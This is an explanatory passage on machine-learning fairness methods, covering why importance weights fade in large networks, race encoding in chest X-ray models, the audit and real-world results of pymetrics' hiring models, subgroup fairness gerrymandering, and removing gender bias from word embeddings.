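Researchers have since found a much simpler way to reduce the encoding of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) compares ways of preparing chest X-rays before training. Cropping each image to the area around the lungs reduced encoding while diagnosis stayed accurate. Blacking out everything except the lungs also reduced encoding, but made diagnosis noticeably worse at outside hospitals. Cropping takes little effort and is easy to check. However, the measured benefit is less encoding, so a hospital would still have to check whether the errors became more equal across racial groups.

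### Why weights can stop working in a large network

Resampling and worst-group training both give some examples more influence, but in a large network that influence can fade as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, networks with heavier weights on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the class weights had no clear effect on how many images were labelled as dogs. Networks with different class weights agreed on 82% of the test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

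The explanation begins with separable data, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters classifies every training example correctly. Large networks can usually find such a setting. Suppose a model gives each example a score, and call the score's size the margin, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary and negative if it is not. Training on a weighted logistic loss minimises

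L = Σ wᵢ × log(1 + e^(−mᵢ))

where wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ its margin. Once every margin is positive, the model can always reduce the loss by making all its parameters larger, so the margins keep growing. The pull of each example on the parameters is wᵢ/(1 + e^(mᵢ)), which for large margins is nearly wᵢ × e^(−mᵢ). An example with a weight of 9 therefore pulls as hard as one with a weight of 1 whose margin is smaller by log 9, or 2.2. An advantage of 2.2 matters a great deal when margins are around 2 and hardly at all when they are around 200.

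A small example in two dimensions shows the effect. Place two X-rays of ill patients at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two of healthy patients at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The model draws a straight line between ill and healthy. With equal weights, the line is vertical and runs through 0, halfway between the two pairs. Now give each ill patient a weight of 9, start all parameters at zero and use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.025, the line moves as follows:

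| Training steps | Horizontal position of the line |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 |
| 10 | −0.66 |
| 100 | −0.34 |
| 1,000 | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | −0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.09 |

At first the weights push the line most of the way towards the healthy patients, so the model classifies nearly every borderline case as ill. It classifies a new patient at −0.3 as ill after 100 steps but healthy after 1,000. The line keeps drifting back towards 0, although the weights never change and the model gets all four training images right throughout.

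The line through 0 is the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on both sides. Its position depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that on separable data a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches this boundary with any positive weights, which affect only how quickly it gets there. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader family of weighting schemes. ("ERM" is ordinary training, which minimises the average error.) If the maximum-margin boundary relies on traces of race, weights that balance race and diagnosis will not remove that reliance in the long run.

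This result has two limits in practice. First, Xu and colleagues also showed that weights keep their effect on any part of the data that the model cannot separate. A model with 15 features, like Amsterdam's, usually cannot sort thousands of cases perfectly, so its weights still matter. Second, training approaches the maximum-margin boundary very slowly, with an error that shrinks only in proportion to 1 over the logarithm of the number of steps, so developers often stop long before the weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases, the results under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically train that model for three or four.

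### Ways to restore the effect

One solution is a penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularisation. It keeps the margins from growing without limit, so reweighting still affects the model. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help, because it doesn't penalise large parameters. They also noted that the effect of the weights then depends on the size of the L2 penalty, and it is not clear how a developer should choose that size.

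Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how much these conditions matter for worst-group training. One of their tasks was to recognise whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond men appeared in only 1,387 of 162,770 training images, so a network could do well by associating blond hair with women. Accuracy in the worst group was:

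| | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained until it fits every image | 41% | 41% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 38% | 87% |
| Early stopping | 25% | 88% |

In the first row, both networks had already fitted nearly every training image in every group, so worst-group training had almost no errors left to correct. The penalty and early stopping did not help by themselves. They forced the network to make some errors, and worst-group training then determined which groups those errors affected. Average accuracy fell by only a few points. In Boston, Yang and colleagues tuned a penalty and stopped training when results for the worst-off group no longer improved, which may be part of the reason worst-group training succeeded there.

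A developer can also balance the data for only the last layer, a simple classifier that combines the network's internal features into a decision. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer, and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. On the hair-colour task, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 47% to 88%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

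This works if the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that by training a network on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. When bird and background did not match, the network classified only 38% of the worst group correctly. With a plain grey background, it was right 94% of the time, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

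The title's claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient has held up less well in medicine. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group, but the network remained susceptible to misleading correlations. The method also requires a set of images with group labels.

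### Balanced labels, unbalanced pictures

Subsampling, or discarding examples until the groups are equal in size, avoids the problem with weights because it changes which examples the network trains on. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it had a lasting effect where weights did not. However, developers can use it to balance groups only if someone has labelled them.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied networks that name the objects or activities in photographs of people. They discarded images until each label appeared equally often with men and with women. They then trained a second model, an "attacker", to guess the person's gender from the labels alone. On the balanced activity photographs, the attacker was right 54% of the time using the true labels and 75% of the time using the first network's outputs. After adjusting for ordinary mistakes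 in the outputs, this gap was 21.6 points, compared with 20.5 before balancing. On the object photographs, it was 10.4 points after balancing and 9.9 before.

They suggested that unlabelled parts of the pictures were responsible. Suppose a set has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but unlabelled children often appear in the cooking scenes. The network may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men in the pictures as a whole, the network will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing the cooking label cannot prevent this. Adversarial removal, which doesn't need a list of such features, reduced the extra leakage by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

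The size of the leakage is probably overstated. The attacker saw yes-or-no labels in one case and the network's numerical scores in the other, and scores can carry more information about gender even if the final answers are no more biased. The comparison before and after balancing is more reliable because the researchers measured leakage the same way both times, and it shows no reduction in the extra leakage.

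Balancing by race has also had little effect on recent medical models. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained encoders, the part of a network that produces the internal features, on chest X-rays from Boston. They trained some on the natural mix of patients and others on equal numbers from each of five racial categories. They then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features to detect 13 conditions, using one decision threshold for all patients. The median gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates was 8.9 points with the natural mix and 9.6 with the balanced mix. However, the researchers trained the final classifiers on unbalanced data, so the experiment does not rule out the last-layer method.

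### Does the model use what it encodes?

Encoding race may be harmless. An X-ray shows the sizes of a patient's ribs, and a network may represent them without using them to diagnose pneumonia. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes, but their own experiments measured only recognition. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that encoding does not necessarily make a model unfair. Their correlations suggest a connection between encoding and unfairness, but a third factor could produce both. For example, the strongest correlations involved age, and the true rates of many diseases differ greatly with age, which can itself create gaps in error rates.

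A paired test would be the most direct way to find out, but no one can change only the signs of race in an X-ray, because they are spread through the image and nobody has isolated them. Researchers can instead remove the information about a group from the network's internal features, retrain its last part and see whether the errors change.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used linear erasure, which removes what a linear classifier could use to recover an attribute. They erased age, sex and race from the features of two encoders and measured how often the resulting models misclassified ill patients as healthy. The gap in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 points to 5.4 with one encoder, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other. Overall diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The models had evidently been using age-related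 information that made their errors less equal.

The result for race was inconclusive. With the first encoder, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4, but three training runs were too few to rule out chance. With the second encoder, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. Linear erasure also left nonlinear traces of sex and race in the second encoder's features. A small neural network could still predict sex from them almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) and race with an AUC of 0.67, so a model could have kept using race.

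Even a clear change would need careful interpretation, because age is medically relevant and erasing it may remove useful information about disease along with an unjustified shortcut. Erasure may also have overcorrected. Before erasure, the first encoder's model underdiagnosed patients aged 80 and over slightly less often than the reference group, and afterwards slightly more often.

Lotfinia and colleagues found evidence that a network can make unequal errors without having learned to recognise race. They tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public encoders. At the Boston hospital, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 points, compared with about four expected by chance. At Stanford, 54 models had significant differences, with a typical gap of six points. In the combined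 results from both hospitals, an encoder with random parameters, which had learned nothing from any image, produced about the same gap as the trained encoders.

They traced the differences to the shared threshold. None of the 117 models differed significantly by race, at either hospital, in how well it ranked ill patients above healthy ones. If a model ranks two groups equally well but gives one higher scores overall, a single threshold will produce more false alarms and fewer missed cases in that group. Among Boston patients under 40 without the condition, the models typically gave false alarms for 28 of 100 white patients and 13 of 100 Hispanic or Latino patients. Among those with the condition, they typically detected it in 70 of 100 white patients and only 50 of 100 Hispanic or Latino patients. Someone who looked only at false alarms would have concluded that the models favoured Hispanic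 or Latino patients.

Some difference in ranking may still exist, because in Boston the test could usually detect only AUC gaps above about 0.08. But the result gives developers a reason to check the threshold before they rebalance the data and retrain a network, as Lotfinia and colleagues recommend. They did not test whether separate thresholds would remove the gaps without harming anyone, and hospitals would have to record each patient's race and use it in the diagnosis. The gap in Boston was also twice as large as at Stanford, so each hospital would probably have to set its own thresholds.

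## Training under a fairness constraint: the pymetrics hiring models

Kamiran and Calders's formula fixes the weights before training starts, and nothing in it checks whether the finished model treats the groups more equally. With a fairness constraint, the developer looks for the most accurate model that stays within a chosen limit:

minimise err(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ c

Here err(h) is the share of examples that model h gets wrong, gap(h) is the difference between the groups, and c is the largest difference allowed. The four-fifths rule also fits this form. It requires that 0.8 times the highest group's selection rate, minus any other group's rate, be at most zero.

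### Putting a price on the gap

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian adds a charge for exceeding the limit to the model's error:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + λ × (gap(h) − c)

The gap has no effect on training if its weight λ is zero, while a very high λ closes the gap but makes the model less accurate. The developer has to use trial and error to find the lowest λ that keeps the model within the limit.

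Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to train under a fairness constraint with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. Each round trains a model with the current penalties, measures the gaps between groups, and raises the penalty for any fairness limit the model exceeds. The updated penalties determine the example weights for the next round of ordinary training.

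Suppose that group A makes up three-quarters of the examples and group B one quarter, and that the last model selected too few people from B. The next round might lower the penalty for selecting someone from B by 0.3 and raise it for someone from A by 0.1, changes that balance across the whole dataset. Before these adjustments, the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. For a member of B who should be selected, the penalty is now 1 for rejection and −0.3 for selection, so the example's weight is the difference, 1.3.

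| | Should be selected | Should be rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Group B | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Amsterdam's weights followed a similar pattern, but these weights change each round with the gap in the model's own decisions. If the discount for group B exceeds 1, the method reverses some labels and trains the algorithm to select people marked for rejection in the data.

When a model is given each person's group, these costs amount to separate cut-offs. In the example, the best model selects members of A whose chance of a positive label is above 55%, and members of B whose chance is above 35%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposes setting such cut-offs directly, after training, for instance so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. This is simpler than repeated training, but the lender must know each applicant's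 group when it decides. A model trained under a constraint doesn't need that information then, because it can meet the limit through proxies, by raising the scores of people with features that are common in group B.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Most methods reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy. Reweighting often left a substantial gap. Separate cut-offs removed it almost entirely, but sometimes made more errors than constrained training did at a similar gap.

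The constraint has two weaknesses even in theory. First, the method produces a set of models, from which the user draws one at random for each decision, and the limit applies to their average. Two models with opposite gaps can therefore meet it together even if neither does alone. Second, the guarantee for new data is weaker for smaller groups. The possible error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is about ten times as large for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000.

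### How pymetrics built its models

The company pymetrics screened job applicants for large employers by having them play 12 short online games, later up to 16, that measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. In 2020 it paid for an outside audit of its claim that it removed bias from every model before an employer used it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, report the results and describe how the company built a model from three sets of players:

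- 50 to 100 of the employer's current staff in the role, chosen for their high performance.
- A sample of past players chosen to resemble the likely applicants.
- A test pool, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group that US regulators recognise.

The model learned to distinguish the high performers from the sample of past players. It was a support vector machine, which finds the maximum-margin boundary between two groups. The version the auditors saw used 64 features of how people played, which did not include race or gender.

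A data scientist then searched for the combination of features that predicted best with the least bias. The company scored the test pool with each model and compared the share of each group that passed. The lowest share had to be more than 80% of the highest, both when the top half passed and when only the top 30% did. If no model was accurate and fair enough, the company reconsidered with the employer which staff to use as training examples, or gave up on building a model.

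Constrained training of the kind Agarwal and colleagues describe requires knowing the demographic group of every training example, but employers were not always willing to share their employees' race and gender. Pymetrics therefore applied its fairness constraint when choosing between trained models, instead of using a Lagrangian during training.

### What the auditors checked

Wilson and colleagues read the source code and the records of seven completed models, including the full data for one. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. The researchers also tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding the system manipulated employee data, but failed. The software allowed a data scientist to release an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

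They examined missing data most closely. When a player skipped part of a game, the company filled the gap with the median value for all players, even though some groups skipped more than others and played differently. Better ways of filling the gaps made no meaningful difference to the fairness results at the cut-offs the company used.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, although the paper says they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The audit's narrow scope matters more than these ties. By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, examine combinations of race and gender, or ask whether the games predict job performance. They warned that the test pool might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, and they relied on the company's checks of models already in use to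 catch the problem, but they did not examine those checks.

### Results for real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, which had no veto over the findings.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, which is above 0.8. The company's own researchers had also pooled their results and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny.

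However, US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants.

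| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those 82 or 47 positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |

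The 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, not the share of Black applicants who applied to them, as the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, has it. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions partly because a gap is easier to establish in a position with many applicants.

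In the 82 positions where the models failed, the gap between the recommendation rates for Black applicants and the most selected group averaged 29 percentage points. If the rates had been equal, the models would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants.

Chance probably doesn't explain most of this. The test is prone to finding gaps because it compares each group with the group that did best in that position, and the best result is partly luck. But it flagged only six of 748 positions for Hispanic applicants, who submitted slightly fewer applications than Black applicants. It flagged 17 positions for women, or 1.75%, and one for men. By this measure, the constraint seems to have worked much better for gender than for race.

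The study also found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, a pattern that comparing groups cannot reveal. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them at several employers. Some of these people may have been a poor match for every job they chose. But a constraint on selection rates would not help the others, because a model can recommend equal shares of every group and still reject the same individuals each time.

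### How pooling hides a gap

A simple case shows how two unfair models can look fair together. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

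Each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, even though the pooled selection rates are equal. The warehouse model's bias in favor of Black applicants does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

Dilution explains more of the pymetrics result than cancellation does. Stanford HAI explains the result with a similar example, but only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, too few for exact cancellation to be the main reason. A gap of 29 points in a quarter of Black applicants' applications comes to about 7.5 points when spread over all of them, and at these selection rates a gap of that size passes the four-fifths rule. The actual pooled gap was even smaller, at 5.8 points, so in the remaining positions Black applicants either did slightly better than white applicants or applied more often to jobs with high pass rates.

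Splitting the data also makes bias harder to detect. The tested positions averaged roughly 200 Black applicants each. With 200 Black and 700 white applicants and selection rates near 50%, a gap would have to be about 11 percentage points for a single significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and correcting for multiple tests increases the gap required. A model that favoured white applicants by five points in every job would pass almost every separate test, but pooling the data would show the gap clearly.

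### Fair to each group and unfair to every combination

The same thing can happen within one job if two protected attributes take the place of the two jobs. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a model that selects only Black men and white women, in a population with equal numbers of all four combinations:

| | Black | White | Both races |
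|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both genders | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can select half of each race and half of each gender, and so exactly meet a constraint on either attribute, while selecting no Black women and no white men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

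Few models are this extreme, but milder forms of the problem are common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites tests in which reweighting, adversarial removal and adjustments after training often satisfied constraints on single attributes but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

In the pymetrics data, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Some of the increase comes from the method, because each subgroup is compared with the highest rate among a larger number of smaller groups, and that rate tends to be higher. Bommasani and colleagues interpret the results as showing similar racial disparities for both genders, with no sign of the checkerboard pattern.

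### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

An auditor could check four combinations by hand, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024. Including groups that leave some attributes unspecified, such as "women over 60", brings the total to about 59,000.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem, that of finding a simple rule that predicts noisy labels. The auditor is looking for a rule, such as "Black and over 50", that picks out people whom the model selects unusually often or rarely. Any such rule also predicts the model's decisions, which serve as the noisy labels, somewhat better than guessing. Researchers believe that no fast method can always find such a rule, even if rules can only join conditions with "and".

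In practice, common learning methods such as logistic regression often find good rules, and an auditor can use them to search for mistreated groups. A successful search gives the auditor a specific group to investigate, but a mistreated group may still exist even if the search finds none.

Kearns and colleagues built this search into training. A learner fits a model, an auditor searches for the group with the largest violation, and the learner trains again with a penalty for that group's gap. The method of Agarwal and colleagues sets penalties in a similar way, but it works through a list of groups instead of searching for them. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues' models still made useful predictions and had roughly equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of those attributes could define. The version they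 ran is guaranteed to reach the best fair solution only in the limit, and only if the search for groups succeeds each time.

Small groups remain a problem because there is too little data about them. If 10,000 applicants are spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, each combination has about ten people. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. A 50-point gap for 1% of the population then counts the same as a one-point gap for half of it, so a small group can fare very badly before the constraint takes effect.

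*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If a model selects 50% of a subgroup and 60% of everyone else, the interval around the ten-point gap extends about 14 points either way when the subgroup has 50 people, so the method counts the gap as zero. With 500 people, the interval extends 4.4 points, and the method counts 5.6. In training, this avoids reducing accuracy to fix gaps that are only noise, and the paper reports a better balance of fairness and accuracy than earlier methods achieve when subgroups are small. But a real ten-point gap against a subgroup of 50 gets almost no correction, because no choice of penalty can make up for the missing data.

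### Why the constraint may have failed

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed each model, and they did not test why models that were supposed to satisfy the four-fifths rule broke it with real applicants.

The most plausible cause is that the applicants differed from the test pool. The company drew the pool from past players across many countries and occupations. Black and white applicants for a finance job in one city may each differ from players of the same race in general. The models recommended 58% of applicants, whereas a cut-off at the middle of the test pool would pass 50% of similar people, which hints at such a difference. This assumes that the company set its cut-offs on that pool, which the audit doesn't state explicitly. Networks for reading X-rays lost their fairness at new hospitals in much the same way.

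The search for the best model could also have produced some failures, because it favoured the most predictive model that passed, and such models may sit just above the limit. With about 2,000 people of each race in the test pool, chance typically moves the measured ratio by 0.03, so a model with a true ratio of 0.77 could pass. This might explain narrow failures, but not gaps of 29 points, which mean a ratio of about 0.55 if the most selected group passes 65% of the time.

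Some of the models may never have gone through the standard fairness test. The data begin in 2018, but the auditors examined the 2020 process. One of the seven completed models they saw was for an employer that had asked for extensive changes to the fairness testing. pymetrics also said it kept testing models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The study does not report whether the company caught and withdrew the models behind the 82 positions, or how many people had applied by then.

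Running those models again on their original test pools would help to separate these explanations. If they passed there, the applicants must have differed from the pool. To study repeated rejection, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. If the share of Black applicants in this group matched the overall share, only about 34 of them would have been Black, too few to compare the races model by model.

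### What the data cannot settle

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, because some employers did not let pymetrics ask and some applicants did not answer. The researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people reported a race, so they expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applicants. The selection rates could also be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

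The study also has no data on job performance, so it cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes how to adjust a gap between groups for differences in risk or merit, but the method requires data on outcomes. Without that data, a low impact ratio is a reason to investigate a model but does not prove that its decisions were unjustified. Under US law, adverse impact can likewise prompt an investigation without making the employer's conduct illegal.

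The study also does not compare the models with the hiring methods they replaced, so the evidence does not support Stanford HAI's statement that such tools "increase racial bias". The records stop in 2022, when another company bought pymetrics. They cover only one vendor's games, and tools that read CVs may behave differently.

### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, relies on independent bias audits to regulate automated hiring tools. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of the data before calculating the impact ratios. The guidance does not address the difference between pooled and separate results. An audit of pymetrics that pooled the data this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed all 82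 positions.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratios for each position. That would have exposed the largest gaps here, but many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable test, so auditors would still need pooled figures to find small gaps that recur across jobs. Better calculations also wouldn't affect employers that publish no audit. Earlier research on the law found that it had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them.

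## Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

A fairness constraint applies to the decisions of one model. When many models take the same data as input, developers can instead try to remove the bias from that data. Researchers have studied this most closely with word embeddings, which give each word a vector, or list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a popular embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Differences between these vectors often match relationships between words. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". But the same arithmetic completes the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with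 "homemaker".

These associations don't simply reflect how often two words occur together. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", probably because writers leave the expected gender unsaid, but the vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male".

### Finding the direction and subtracting it

Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and measured the similarity of two words by their inner product, multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. The inner product is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles.

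They then took ten pairs of words, such as she and he, woman and man, and Mary and John, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have other meanings ("man" is also a verb), but one direction, the gender direction g, accounted for most of the variation among them. A word's projection on g, written w·g, measures how far the word leans towards one gender. Among 327 occupations, the average size of the projection was 0.08, and crowd workers tended to rate occupations that leaned further as more stereotyped (a correlation of 0.51).

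To debias a word that should be neutral, the method subtracts its projection and restores the length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|

A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g, which leaves "babysit" equally close to both. Someone has to decide which words, like "mother", keep their gender. The researchers picked 218 with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449.

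Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before this treatment and 6% after it. The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) separates gender from other information during training. Its version of GloVe, another common embedding method, pushes male and female words apart in the last coordinate of the vector and keeps the other coordinates of neutral words at right angles to the gender direction. A user can then drop the last coordinate.

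They also tested their vectors in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program scored 76.2 on sentences where the pronoun matched the occupation's gender stereotype and 46.0 on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender switched, a gap of 30.2 points. Their vectors reduced the gap to 20.5, or to 16.1 without the gender coordinate. Bolukbasi and colleagues' subtraction reduced it to 15.7.

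### What was left after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the gender associations had gone or had only stopped showing up along g. They used each word's projection in the original embedding as its "old" gender and tried to recover it from the debiased vectors in four ways:

- They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by position alone.
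- They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.
- They counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the word's old projection.
- They repeated the neighbour count for a list of professions.

| | Original Google News vectors | After subtraction | Ordinary GloVe | Zhao and colleagues' version |
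|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match old gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Women's first names also remained closer to words about family and the arts, and men's to words about careers, mathematics and science. All these differences were statistically significant, though the science difference was barely so after subtraction.

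Gonen and Goldberg argued that discrimination is more likely to come from links between stereotyped words than from links to "he" and "she". For example, a program that screens CVs could learn from past decisions to prefer words typical of men's CVs, even when no CV states a gender, although they did not build such a program.

Some of the clustering is harmless. The male-leaning words included "rookie", "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", which any good embedding would place together because they are about sport. The 92.5% therefore overstates how much unjustified association survived. It was also measured on the 1,000 most extreme words out of about 26,000. Even so, a word about sport can be a proxy for gender in a CV.

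### Why subtraction changes so little

Any two word vectors w and v can each be split into a part along g and a part at right angles to it. Their similarity splits in the same way:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

Here w⊥ and v⊥ are the parts of w and v that remain after subtraction. Removing g therefore changes the inner product of w and v by only (w·g)(v·g), the product of two usually small numbers.

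Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.6 and projections of 0.3 and 0.25 on the gender direction, both of which are large. Subtraction lowers the similarity by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, to 0.525. The shortened vectors have lengths of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954 and √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.968, so restoring them to length 1 raises the similarity to 0.525 / (0.954 × 0.968), or about 0.57. For two occupations with the average projection of 0.08, subtraction removes only 0.08² = 0.0064.

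Removing the gender direction changes the similarity between two words more when they have little else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. They called this indirect bias. After debiasing, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations close to "softball". But "nurse" and "caregiver" are similar in many other ways, so their similarity hardly changes.

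### Repeated projection

One response was to keep removing gender directions until none was left. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated both steps with a new classifier each time. They called this method iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Removing learned directions worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. After the researchers removed ten directions defined by word pairs, a linear classifier could still recover gender 80.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds, no better than guessing. The clusters also disappeared, and the associations between first names and stereotyped words were no longer significant.

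The neighbours of professions changed much less. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, although Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that "chemist" may have male-leaning neighbours because other scientific words once leaned male. A small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than guessing on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure doesn't show that the information is gone.

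Results for other attributes are less encouraging. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) applied INLP to BERT, an early language model, and to two smaller related models. Removing gender information lowered the models' combined score on two tests of stereotyped sentences, but removing race information didn't, and it made the models less accurate.

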